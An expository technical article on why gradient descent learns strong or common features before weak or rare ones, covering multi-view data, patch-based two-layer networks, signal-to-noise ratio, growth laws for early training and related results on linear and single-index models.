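# Why gradient descent can fail to learn weak features: multi-view data and signal-to-noise ratio in early training

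## Features, patches and gradient descent

A neural network learns to classify inputs by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in many small steps to reduce its error on a set of labelled examples. A large network will usually end up classifying all of those examples correctly, but it can still miss a pattern that would have helped it on new data, even when its weights could easily have represented that pattern. Small or rare patterns are the most likely to be missed. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to explain this by proving what gradient descent does, step by step, on artificial data in which they have planted the useful patterns.

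In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) give the example of a network trained to detect cows from photographs in which most of the cows face right. The network may learn to detect right-facing cows, then fit the few left-facing ones by memorising accidental details of their photographs. Training accuracy is then 100%, but the network is likely to misclassify a new photograph of a left-facing cow because the photograph has none of the memorised details.

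Real networks show a gap similar to the one in the cow thought experiment. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The copies reached roughly 100% accuracy on the training photographs and averaged 71.66% on new ones. They then trained a fresh network of the same design, on the same photographs, to reproduce the averaged outputs of the ten (knowledge distillation). It scored 73.74% on new photographs, so the design could support a better classifier than ordinary training had found. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to features that the single networks had missed, though the accuracy figures alone cannot establish that.

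### Training error and test error

The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same distribution, which is estimated in practice on examples held out from training. Only the test error shows whether the network has learned anything useful.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that training error can be a poor guide to test error. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 85.75% on the test photographs. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again reached 100% in training but only 9.78% on the test, about what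 guessing would give. The random labels had no relation to the photographs, so the network must have memorised every example.

A network with more weights than training examples is over-parameterised, and the extra weights make it possible to memorise the whole training set. Yet such networks often do well on new data, and ten years after the random-label experiments there is still no agreed explanation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, examine the popular answer that training prefers simple solutions among all those that fit, and object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual fitted network to a low test error. The theory of feature learning avoids this difficulty by assuming data of one particular form. This makes its results less general, but it allows researchers to prove which patterns a network will learn from such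 data.

### An input as a list of patches

In this theory, an input X is a list of patches, each a vector of d numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a 64 by 64 pixel image, which can be split into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 48 numbers. Patches can also come from the output of an earlier layer of a network, which divides up in the same way.

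A feature is a direction in the space of patches whose presence in a patch carries information about the label. If v is a unit vector in that direction, a patch containing the feature is a·v, where a, the feature's norm, measures how strongly the feature appears. In the two-class case, the label y is +1 or −1 and the patch is y·a·v, so the two classes differ in sign. Most of the proofs also assume that different features are orthogonal.

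*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives a dog's face and tail as examples of features. Either is enough to identify the animal. Features that are each enough to identify the same class are called the views of that class. The tail may be harder to learn, because it takes up a small part of the picture or because few pictures show it. Here, a weak feature is a useful feature that contributes little to the gradient because it is small or rare.

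The grass behind the dog stands for the noise patch, a part of the input that is random, unrelated to the label and different in each example. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, draw the noise patch ξ from a Gaussian distribution whose samples are all at right angles to the feature. Two such random vectors are nearly at right angles when the dimension d is large. At d = 10,000, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01. A network can therefore respond strongly to the noise patch of one training example with hardly any effect on its response to the others. Fitting an example this way is memorisation, and it doesn't help the network classify new examples, because their noise patches point in different directions.

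*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several other uses of the word "feature", including a direction in the space of a network's hidden activations. In the theorems about patches, a feature is a direction in the input.

### The two-layer network

A filter is a weight vector w with as many entries as a patch. The network takes the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ of the filter with every patch x. On a patch a·v this equals a·⟨w, v⟩, which is large if the filter points along v and close to zero if it does not. So ⟨w, v⟩ measures how far the filter has learned the feature, and the proofs consist mostly of tracking how it changes from one step to the next.

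Cao and colleagues use a convolutional network, meaning one that applies the same filters to all patches, with R filters for each of the two classes j = +1 and j = −1:

F_j(X) = (1/R) · Σ_r Σ_{x in X} φ(⟨w_{j,r}, x⟩)

f(X) = F_{+1}(X) − F_{−1}(X)

The sign of f(X) is the predicted class. Because the filters are shared, a feature's position in the input doesn't matter. The second layer only averages the responses and subtracts one class's total from the other's. Its weights are fixed at +1/R and −1/R, so training changes only the filters.

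The activation φ is zero for negative inputs and behaves like z^q for small positive ones. Cao and colleagues use φ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly use q = 4 and make the function linear above a small threshold. Raising small inputs to a power like this suppresses weak matches. With q = 4, for example, an input of 0.1 gives an output of 0.0001. Small traces of a feature spread over hundreds of patches therefore add up to very little.

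Practitioners more often use the plain ReLU, max(0, z). *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to it, and Oh and colleagues use it too. The choice affects early learning because gradient descent multiplies each contribution to a weight update by the slope of φ. The slope of z^q is tiny when z is tiny, whereas the slope of the ReLU is 1 at every positive input.

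The networks in these papers have enough capacity to learn the weak features. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that two filters per class, one along each of the class's two features, would classify their data correctly, and Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for their own data. Allen-Zhu and Li train many more filters because the extra ones make optimisation easier.

Papers in this area write the same quantities in different letters. Cao and colleagues, for instance, have ‖μ‖ for a, and σ_p√d for s. One set of symbols will serve for all of them:

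| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | norm of a feature |
| p | frequency of a feature: the share of examples that contain it |
| s | norm of the noise patch |
| a/s | signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) |
| n | number of training examples |
| n_k = p·n | number of training examples that carry view k |
| σ0 | initialisation scale: the standard deviation of the starting weights |
| q | power of the activation near zero |
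| d | number of entries in a patch |
| R | number of filters per class |
| m | margin of an example |
| g | example weight |
| η | learning rate, which sets the size of a step |

### Gradient descent and the weight of an example

The margin of an example is m = y·f(X). It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows as the output moves further to the right side of zero. The logistic loss turns the margin into a penalty, log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls towards zero as m grows without ever reaching it. Gradient descent computes the average loss over the n training examples and moves every filter a short way in the direction that lowers it fastest. Written out for one filter, a step is

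w_{j,r} ← w_{j,r} + (η/(nR)) · Σ_i g_i · j·y_i · Σ_{x in X_i} φ′(⟨w_{j,r}, x⟩) · x

Each example i adds its own patches to the filter. The sign j·y_i decides whether it adds or subtracts them, and the slope φ′ favours patches to which the filter already responds. The remaining factor is the example weight, the size of the derivative of the loss:

g = 1/(1 + e^m)

The weight is 0.5 at margin 0, 0.12 at margin 2 and about 0.007 at margin 5. A misclassified example with margin −2 has a weight of 0.88.

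Suppose 1,000 training examples all have margin 0, so their weights add up to 500. If the network then learns a feature that 900 of them contain, and brings those 900 to margin 5, their combined weight falls from 450 to about 6. Those 900 examples now contribute very little to learning any other feature they contain, while the remaining 100 keep their combined weight of 50. Allen-Zhu and Li rely on the same effect in their proof, which uses the multi-class version of the loss.

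Training continues after the training error reaches zero because the loss is still positive. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in linear models, the examples with the smallest margins then come to dominate the gradient, and the classifier keeps improving, but extremely slowly. Its distance from its final direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t after t steps, so it only halves between the thousandth step and the millionth. If deeper networks behave similarly, training for longer is a poor way to learn a feature the network has missed.

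Cao and colleagues build their analysis on another consequence of the update rule. Each step adds multiples of training patches, so a trained filter always equals its starting value plus a multiple of the feature and a multiple of each example's noise patch. The feature recurs in n_k examples, which all push the filter in the same direction, while each noise patch occurs in only one. Training loss is equally low whether the feature's multiple grows large and the noise multiples stay small, or the reverse. Test loss is low in the first case and high in the second.

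### Small random initialisation

In this theory, every filter entry starts as an independent Gaussian random variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ0. The inner product of a new filter with a feature patch then has standard deviation a·σ0, and with a noise patch about s·σ0. The randomness is necessary because z^q has zero slope at zero, so filters that started at exactly zero would never move.

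Because the scale σ0 is small, the outputs start near zero and all the example weights start near 0.5. Early training is the stage when this still holds, so every example affects the model's weights about equally. Cao and colleagues prove that large differences between the feature's multiple and the noise multiples develop during this stage and persist for the rest of training, after the example weights have begun to fall.

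The proof needs strong assumptions. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to be at least on the order of R⁴n⁴. With 100 examples, n⁴ is 100 million, while a small colour patch contains 48 numbers. Kou and colleagues reduced the n⁴ to roughly n². Shen and colleagues also assume d far above n², but believe that d far above n would be enough. They list other simplifications, such as computing each step from the whole training set, whereas practitioners use a small random batch. They think none of these is essential. The theorems are best read as exact accounts of a simple case in which memorising is easy, and their numerical thresholds need testing before anyone applies them to real networks.

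### Fixed features in kernel models

Small initialisation also separates this theory from an older one. A very wide network with a suitable starting scale barely moves its weights W from their starting values W0, and its output is then close to a linear function of the change:

f(W, X) ≈ f(W0, X) + ⟨W − W0, ∇f(W0, X)⟩

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, the gradient ∇f(W0, X) acts as a list of features fixed before training, and training changes only how the network combines them. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that a wide network must start with small outputs to leave the NTK regime and change its internal features.

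Practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, according to the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026). On CIFAR-10, the best single kernel model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained reached 76.66% test accuracy, while their ordinary networks reached between 93% and 97%. But the advantage depends on the task and the amount of data. Göring and colleagues found that networks and their own tangent kernels performed about equally well on CIFAR-10 with up to about 10,000 training examples. On certain synthetic tasks, the networks were ahead by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples.

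Göring and colleagues also measured how much the tangent kernel changed during training. On CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on shuffled labels. A large change in a network's internal features is therefore not evidence that the new features are useful, since memorising noise also changes the filters.

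## Multi-view data

In 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li proposed a data distribution in which most examples contain more evidence for their label than a classifier needs. They introduce it with a small two-class example. Class 1 has two features, v1 and v2, and class 2 has two others, v3 and v4. An example of class 1 takes one of three forms:

- in 80% of cases, v1 + v2 + 0.1·(v3 or v4) + noise
- in 10% of cases, v1 + 0.1·(v3 or v4) + noise
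- in 10% of cases, v2 + 0.1·(v3 or v4) + noise

Class 2 follows the same pattern with the two pairs exchanged. Examples that contain both features of their class are multi-view, and the other 20% are single-view.

The model is meant to resemble photographs. The views of a car could be its wheels, headlights and windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but one taken from the front may show no wheels. The term with weight 0.1 stands for an accidental resemblance to another class, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye.

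Out of 1,000 examples of class 1, 900 contain v1 and 900 contain v2, so neither feature is rare. Both also have the same norm. But a classifier that detects only v1 gets 900 examples right and needs v2 only for the other 100. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single network usually stops at about this point, having learned one view of each class and memorised the remaining examples.

### The formal distribution

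The theorems concern a larger version with K classes, where K must be "sufficiently large". One input arises as follows:

1. Draw the label y at random from the K classes. Each class j has two views, the unit vectors v_{j,1} and v_{j,2}, and all 2K of these vectors are orthogonal.
2. List the features that the input will contain. Both views of class y are always on the list. Each feature of another class joins them with probability h/K, where h is between 1 and K^0.2, so the input contains about 2h features that belong to other classes.
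3. Divide the input into P = K² patches, and give every feature on the list a fixed number of patches of its own. They can be anywhere in the input.
4. Fill each of these patches with x = z·v + Σ α_{v′}·v′ + ξ. The coefficient z is the strength of the patch's own feature v, and plays the part of the norm a. The sum is feature noise, made up of faint traces of any of the 2K features, with every α between 0 and γ = K^(−1.5). The last term, ξ, is Gaussian noise.
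5. Fill the remaining patches with feature noise and Gaussian noise alone.

With K = 100 classes, there are 10,000 patches, and each trace of a feature in the feature noise has a strength of at most 0.001. In a patch without a feature, the Gaussian noise has norm s of about K^(−0.5), or 0.1.

Multi-view and single-view examples differ in the strengths z. The table gives the total strength of a feature, summed over its patches.

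| Feature | Multi-view example | Single-view example |
|---|---|---|
| One view of the correct class, picked at random | at least 1, for instance 1 to 2 | at least 1, for instance 1 to 2 |
| The other view of the correct class | at least 1, for instance 1 to 2 | about K^(−0.01) |
| A listed feature of another class | at most 0.4, for instance 0.2 to 0.4 | close to 0 for very large K |

In the small example, a single-view input lacks its second view. In the formal version, the second view is only fainter, and the difference is large only when K is enormous, since K^(−0.01) is 0.95 for 100 classes and reaches 0.1 only when K is 10^100. Allen-Zhu and Li give K^(−0.01) as an illustration, and their full theorems allow a wider range of parameters, but it shows how far the limit in a theorem can be from any real data set.

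The last parameter is μ, the share of single-view examples, which was 20% in the small example. In the formal version, μ shrinks as K grows, and the number of training examples is n = K^1.2/μ. With K = 100 and μ = 1%, the training set has about 25,000 examples, of which about 250 are single-view, or two or three per class. The definition also allows one view of a class to be consistently stronger than the other, but it does not require a weak feature.

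The theorem requires many classes because each class has only two views. Allen-Zhu and Li say they could adapt the proof to a fixed number of classes, such as two, by giving each class more views. Each network would then learn some subset of those views.

### Why linear classifiers fail

A linear classifier multiplies every number in the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it counts a feature in proportion to its total strength, however thinly the feature is spread. In the formal distribution, the traces of one wrong feature can add up to γP = K^0.5 over all the patches. With 100 classes this is 10, while a view of the correct class may have a total strength of only 1. In the two-layer network with q = 4, the same total of 10, split into 10,000 traces of 0.001, contributes only about 10,000 × 10^(−12), or one hundred-millionth.

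This comparison of sizes falls short of a proof. If every input contained the same traces, a linear classifier could simply subtract them, so the argument depends on their varying from one input to the next, which the definition permits. Shen and colleagues give a full proof for a simplified two-class distribution of their own. Each example contains one view with strength 1, plus traces of features that point to the wrong class. Suppose first that the classifier gives every feature the same positive weight. It then fails whenever the traces add up to more than 1. If the common weight is negative, it fails whenever they add up to less than 1. For unequal weights, the proof applies the same reasoning to the feature and position with the smallest weight. The error of any linear classifier is therefore greater than

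(1/P) · min(π, 1 − π) · p_min

where π is the probability that the traces add up to more than 1, and p_min is the frequency of the rarest view. A network with a single filter, equal to the sum of all the views, makes no errors on the same data.

The guaranteed error can be very small. It is 0.05% with 100 patches, π = 0.5 and a rarest view that appears in 10% of examples. The bound includes the factor 1/P because the classifier may use different weights at different positions. If the classifier must use the same weights at every position, the factor disappears and the bound rises to 5%.

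Allen-Zhu and Li write that low-degree polynomials similarly fail because they cannot be both almost flat near zero and roughly linear further out. They also conjecture that no kernel method can learn the distribution efficiently.

### Three variants

Later papers changed the distribution to study features that are actually weak. Shen and colleagues made some views rare. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) put a small feature in every example and a much stronger one in most of them. Cao and colleagues kept only one feature and one noise patch. All three papers use two classes.

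| Model | Useful features in an example | How the features differ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Both views at full strength in a share 1 − μ of examples, one in the rest | Both are common; one may be stronger | Gaussian noise and feature noise in every patch |
| Shen and colleagues | Exactly one of several views | Frequency p: one view is common and the others are rare. All have a = 1 | One strong noise patch, with faint wrong-class features in the other patches |
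| Lu and colleagues | The weak feature always, the strong one usually | Norm a: the weak feature has at most 1/100 of the strong one's norm | One noise patch, or two if the strong feature is absent |
| Cao and colleagues | The same single feature always | There is no second feature | One noise patch, orthogonal to the feature |

These choices determine which failures a model can show. In the data of Shen and colleagues, no example contains two views at full strength. Learning the common view therefore does not reduce the weight of examples that contain a rare one, and a rare view competes mainly with the noise patch in the same example. Gradient starvation requires examples that contain both features, as most do in the data of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Lu and colleagues. The model of Cao and colleagues includes only the competition between one feature and the noise, which makes the effect of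 the ratio a/s easiest to see.

Lu and colleagues also ran a numerical experiment on their model with 16 training examples, 14 of which contained the strong feature. The strong feature had norm 2, the weak feature 0.4 and the noise patch about 0.8, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of 2.5 and 0.5. The strong feature was only five times as large as the weak one, whereas the theorem assumes a factor of 100.

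### Multi-view learning and spurious features

"Multi-view learning" is also the name of a different, older field, in which the views are separate sources of data about the same thing, such as the sound and pictures of a video or the readings of several sensors. The designer knows which data come from which source and can build a separate network for each. In the model of Allen-Zhu and Li, the network receives a single input, and nothing in it indicates which patch holds which view or how many views there are.

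A spurious feature is harder to tell apart from a view, because both predict the label in the training data. Shen and colleagues describe spurious features as noise vectors that appear in more than one example. In their sketch, a vector u appears in a share p₊ of one class and a smaller share p₋ of the other. It is the same in both classes, like grass in photographs with and without cows. Early in training, examples from the two classes push the filters in opposite directions along u, so the net push depends on the difference p₊ − p₋. If grass appears in 80% of the cow photographs and 30% of the others, the difference is 0.5. A view y·v changes sign with the label, so all the examples that contain it push the filters in the same direction.

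Lu and colleagues interpret the strong feature in their data as background or domain information, and the weak feature as something like the shape of the object. The strong feature always has the correct sign when it is present, so it is a view by the definition used here. It would become spurious if the network were later used where the same background accompanied other labels. The training data could be identical in both cases, so analyzing that data alone cannot settle whether the feature is a view or spurious.

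### Hard cases

Views may be correlated. In the 80/10/10 example they are almost independent once the class is known, since two independent views with frequency 0.9 would give 81% of examples with both, 9% with each one alone and 1% with neither. Real views often disappear together. For example, a car that is far away or badly lit loses both its wheels and its headlights. The multi-view model has no such examples, because even a single-view example contains one view at full strength. If two views always occurred together, a network that missed one would lose no accuracy on new data from the same distribution. Missing it would matter only if the views later appeared separately.

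The directions of two views can also overlap. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, a filter that points along the first view has an inner product with the second view half as large as with the first. This may be enough to classify examples that contain only the second view, in which case the two views behave much like one. Allen-Zhu and Li say that their results extend to nearly orthogonal features, but this extension does not cover strong overlap.

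Some evidence works only in combination. A wheel distinguishes a car from a cat but not from a lorry, so it is not a view of "car" if lorries are one of the classes. In an extreme case, one patch contains +u or −u, another contains +w or −w, and the label is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Neither patch alone carries any information about the label, so the data contain no features in the sense used here. The two-layer network cannot classify them either. It adds up a separate response g for each patch, and so

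[g(u) + g(w)] + [g(−u) + g(−w)] = [g(u) + g(−w)] + [g(−u) + g(w)]

The two outputs on the left should be positive and the two on the right negative, which is impossible if their sums are equal. If both parts are in the same patch, the problem disappears, because the vectors u + w and −u − w are then two ordinary views of class +1. A deeper network can bring separate parts together in its earlier layers, so a combination that is not a view in the input may become one in a later layer.

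An experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that what counts as a view depends on the network's architecture. Their inputs had 15 pixels, one containing a pattern that indicated the class and the rest containing noise. The pattern would be a single feature for the two-layer network, but they trained a network with two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and a final linear layer, which can treat positions differently. They started from a training set with the pattern spread evenly over the pixels, then added more examples with the pattern at pixel 3. Unless the noise was very strong, the added examples did not improve accuracy on a balanced test set and sometimes lowered it, so the same pattern at different pixels acted like separate views.

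A definition of a view based only on the data would have to be something like "any part of the input that is enough to determine the label". This is too broad, because half the pixels of a car photograph are probably enough, and there are astronomically many ways to choose half the pixels. Researchers avoid the problem in artificial data by planting the views themselves. With photographs, they have to choose what kind of unit to treat as a possible view. When Allen-Zhu and Li looked for multiple views in CIFAR-100, they used the channels of an intermediate layer in a trained ResNet, so the candidate views depended partly on that network's training.

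## How feature strength sets the speed of early learning

Small features and rare features both produce weak gradients, but size and frequency don't affect the gradient equally. During early training, the update rule reduces to a short differential equation for each feature. The solutions give the time a filter takes to learn a strong feature, and how little it will have learned of the weaker ones by then.

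### The growth law

Take a filter w of class +1 and a feature with direction v, norm a and frequency p. Their overlap is z = a·⟨w, v⟩, the number that the activation receives when the filter meets the patch a·v. Suppose that z starts out positive, as it does for about half the filters. One step of gradient descent then acts on it as follows:

1. The example weights, all still near 0.5, contribute only a constant factor.
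2. A share p of the examples contain the feature. Those of class +1 each add a multiple of a·v to the filter. Those of class −1 contain −a·v, to which the filter does not respond.
3. The slope of the activation, q·z^(q−1), scales each contribution.
4. Adding a·v to the filter raises z by a², because z is the inner product of the filter with a·v.
5. All other patches are at right angles to v and leave z unchanged.

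Dropping constants such as the learning rate, and treating the steps as continuous time, gives the growth law:

z′ = p·a²·z^(q−1), starting from z(0) ≈ σ0·a

For q above 2, its solution is

z^(2−q) = z(0)^(2−q) − (q−2)·p·a²·t

and z reaches order one after a time of about

T ≈ 1/((q−2)·p·a^q·σ0^(q−2))

By then the filter responds strongly enough to change the margins of the examples that contain the feature, so early training is over for those examples.

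Two earlier results are special cases. Shen and colleagues give all features the same norm, so their learning time of 1/(p·σ0^(q−2)) depends on no property of the feature except its frequency. Cao and colleagues put one feature in every example, so its norm is the only property of the feature that affects the learning time. They prove that a filter learns it within a time of order R/(η·a^q·σ0^(q−2)), up to logarithmic factors.

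Learning time is inversely proportional to a feature's frequency, because doubling the number of examples that contain the feature doubles its gradient. It is also inversely proportional to the feature's norm raised to the power q. Two of those powers come from the a² in the growth law, and the other q − 2 come from the starting overlap, which is proportional to the norm. With q = 3, halving a feature's norm delays it as much as cutting its frequency to an eighth, and a feature with a hundredth of the norm takes a million times as long to learn.

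A network has many filters, but only one needs to learn the feature. The relevant starting overlap is therefore the largest among the filters, which is somewhat above σ0·a.

### A worked example

The table shows the overlap z for three features, with q = 3, σ0 = 0.01 and constants dropped. The growth law applies to each feature separately.

| Feature | t = 0 | t = 55 | t = 100 | t = 110 | z reaches 1 at |
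|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and large (p = 0.9, a = 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 1 | t = 110 |
| Rare (p = 0.1, a = 1) | 0.010 | 0.0106 | 0.0111 | 0.0112 | t = 990 |
| Small (p = 0.9, a = 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.0057 | about t = 880 |

The strong feature's overlap takes half of the learning time to double, then grows from 0.1 to 1 in the last 10 time units. A plot of the loss shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Meanwhile, the other two overlaps hardly change. At t = 110, the filter's response to the rare feature is 0.0112³, or about one millionth.

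The last column assumes the law continues to hold, but it may fail once example weights start to fall. The overlaps with the noise patches also grow by a law of the same form and may reach order one first.

### Why curvature widens the gap

When q = 1, the right-hand side of the law is p·a², so each overlap grows at a constant speed proportional to the feature's strength. When q = 2, each overlap grows exponentially at the rate p·a². The next table shows the overlaps for three weaker features when the overlap for the common, large feature reaches 1, again with a starting scale of 0.01.

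| q | Stopping time | Slightly rarer (p = 0.8, a = 1) | Rare (p = 0.1, a = 1) | Small (p = 0.9, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

A feature with p = 0.8 is almost as common as one with p = 0.9. With q = 1 its overlap is also almost as large, but with q = 3 it is only a twelfth as large. This happens because the relative growth rate, z′/z = p·a²·z^(q−2), increases with z when q is above 2, so a feature that gets slightly ahead extends its lead faster and faster.

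Starting from the same overlap, a feature with p = 0.1 takes nine times as long as one with p = 0.9 for every q, so curvature does not affect this ratio. It does affect how much of the rare feature the network has learned when the common one begins to dominate, which matters because the example weights start to fall at that point.

The starting scale has a similar effect. Dividing σ0 by ten multiplies the learning time by 10 for q = 3 and by 100 for q = 4. For q = 2 it only raises the stopping time from 5.1 to 7.7, and for q = 1 it makes almost no difference. In the example with q = 3, the overlap with the rare feature would be ten times smaller when the strong feature reached 1, because that overlap stays close to its starting value.

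### Sequential learning in linear networks

Strength also sets the order of learning in multi-layer networks with no activation function. A two-layer network of this kind can only compute a linear map, W2·W1·x, but its training is nonlinear because the two weight matrices multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) reported long plateaus followed by rapid transitions in these networks, much like those of the growth law.

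Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction. The singular value λ measures the strength of a mode. (Most papers write s, which stands for the noise norm here.) A mode that starts at a small value ε takes a time of

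(τ/λ)·ln(λ/ε)

to come close to its final value λ, where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. In their example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than those that separate bird from fish or flower from tree, so the network learns the broad distinction first.

Suppose two modes have λ = 2 and λ = 1, and both start at 0.001. In the exact solution, the stronger mode reaches half its final value at t = 1.9τ, when the weaker one has reached only 4% of its own. The weaker mode reaches half its final value at 3.5τ. In a network with no hidden layer, every mode that starts near zero reaches half its final value at about 0.7τ, whatever its strength. The stronger mode is therefore learned first because the two layers are multiplied together. In the growth law, one layer behaves like q = 1 and two layers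 like q = 2.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, followed such a network from a random start, with many modes to learn at once. The network's directions first turn towards those of the modes while the loss stays at its initial value. The singular values grow later, and by time t the network has learned those above roughly

log(1/ρ)/(2t)

where ρ is proportional to the square of the starting weights, as long as the network has enough hidden units. Training for twice as long thus halves the strength of the weakest mode that it learns. The result assumes inputs with uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and describes how well the network fits the training data. Its performance on new data would depend on further assumptions.

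Some nonlinear networks learn features in a similar order. Kunin (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analysed two-layer networks with a quadratic activation that learn to add numbers modulo a fixed number, and found that they learn frequency components in decreasing order of size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added to each image of a handwritten digit one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit's class. They trained a convolutional network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The network relied on the digit's shape alone for much of early training when the pixel was dim, but the pixel became the dominant feature when it was bright enough. The brightness corresponds to the norm a, so the experiment agrees with the growth law, at least in direction. Spectral optimisers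 such as Muon learn the two features at a more equal pace.

### Changing the assumptions

The growth law assumes a small initialisation, orthogonal features and a fixed second layer.

For q = 3, the proof by Cao and colleagues requires the initialisation scale σ0 to be at most of order 1/(R²·n), divided by the larger of the norms a and s. With R = 10 filters per class, n = 100 examples and both norms equal to 1, this limit is of order 0.0001. A larger σ0 weakens the separation between features. If σ0 were 0.5 in the worked example, the overlap with the rare feature would already be 0.53 when the overlap with the common feature reached 1, although the law is only a rough guide at that scale.

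If two features are not orthogonal, learning one also changes the filter's overlap with the other. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. When the first overlap rises by 1, the second changes by about c times the ratio of the second feature's norm to the first's. In the worked example, a cosine of 0.1 would bring the overlap with the rare feature to about 0.11 at t = 110, ten times what it would reach if the features were orthogonal. A negative cosine would push this overlap below zero, and the filter would stop responding to the rare feature in examples of that feature's own class. Noise patches can have the same effect if they are not exactly orthogonal to the features. Shen and colleagues neglect this only when s^q/√d is much smaller than p, which is harder to satisfy for a rare feature.

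Training more layers changes the power in the law. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at scale one. The output then starts with r small factors, which leaves r − 1 of them in the gradient of each small layer, just as the slope z^(q−1) has q − 1. They prove that the first plateau lasts for a time proportional to:

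- 1/Γ for r = 1
- (1/Γ)·log(1/ε) for r = 2
- (1/Γ)·ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more

Γ is the length of the average of y·x, which measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the target. These three regimes match q = 1, q = 2 and q above 2. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) gives a matching result for a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of three weights. Selecting a feature takes time proportional to 1/σ0, as with q = 3, while the time to fit its coefficient afterwards does not depend on σ0. In the patch network, a trainable second layer that also started small would add another small factor, raising the effective power from q to q + 1.

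Rawal and DeWeese also found a case in which strong and weak features start to grow together. It occurs with activations such as tanh, which have a nonzero slope at zero, so the network is nearly linear while its weights are small. If the network has a single output, training initially pushes the weights in one direction, along the average of y·x. The overlaps with all the features therefore grow in fixed proportions during the first escape from the plateau.

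Deep networks may not all learn their features one at a time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of sequential learning for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

### Slow starts from weak correlation

A feature can be present in every input at full strength and still be slow to learn. In a single-index model, the input x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target depends only on the component of x along one hidden direction u. A multi-index model has several hidden directions. Learning u can be slow because a randomly initialized filter is almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about 1/√d. Depending on the target, the early gradient may do little to rotate the filter toward u.

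The information exponent k* is the lowest degree, above zero, of a polynomial in the inputs that correlates with the target. If the target is u·x, then k* = 1. If the target is (u·x)², then k* = 2, because x and −x have the same target, so any linear correlation cancels out.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, show that the expected gradient shrinks in proportion to the (k*−1)th power of the overlap with u. This has the same form as the growth law, with k* in place of q and 1/√d in place of σ0. In standard SGD, the random error in a gradient computed from one example is also much larger than the expected gradient, so the weights move almost like a random walk. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, as a result, the loss stays almost unchanged for on the order of d^(k*−1) steps when k* is at least 2. For the target (u·x)²·exp(−(u·x)²),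 k* is 4, so with d = 100 this is on the order of a million steps.

In one of their examples, which resembles the case of two patches whose signs have to agree, the target is a product of zero-mean functions of several hidden directions. Its information exponent equals the number of directions, so each additional factor multiplies the number of steps by about d.

In the patch model, a view y·a·v changes sign with the label, so averaging y times the patches over the training set would reveal it. Learning still starts slowly because the activation is flat near zero. By contrast, in an index model with k* above 1, the average of y·x tends to zero as the number of examples grows, so the target itself makes learning difficult.

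Both kinds of slowness appear in a theorem by Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their target is a sum of functions of many orthogonal hidden directions with unequal strengths, and they train both layers of the network at once. For k* above 2, the network learns a direction at a time proportional to

1/(strength × starting overlap^(k*−2))

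The network learns almost all of the direction in a short period around that time. If the feature strengths follow a power law, the many sudden drops in loss add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that a network learned its features at the same time.

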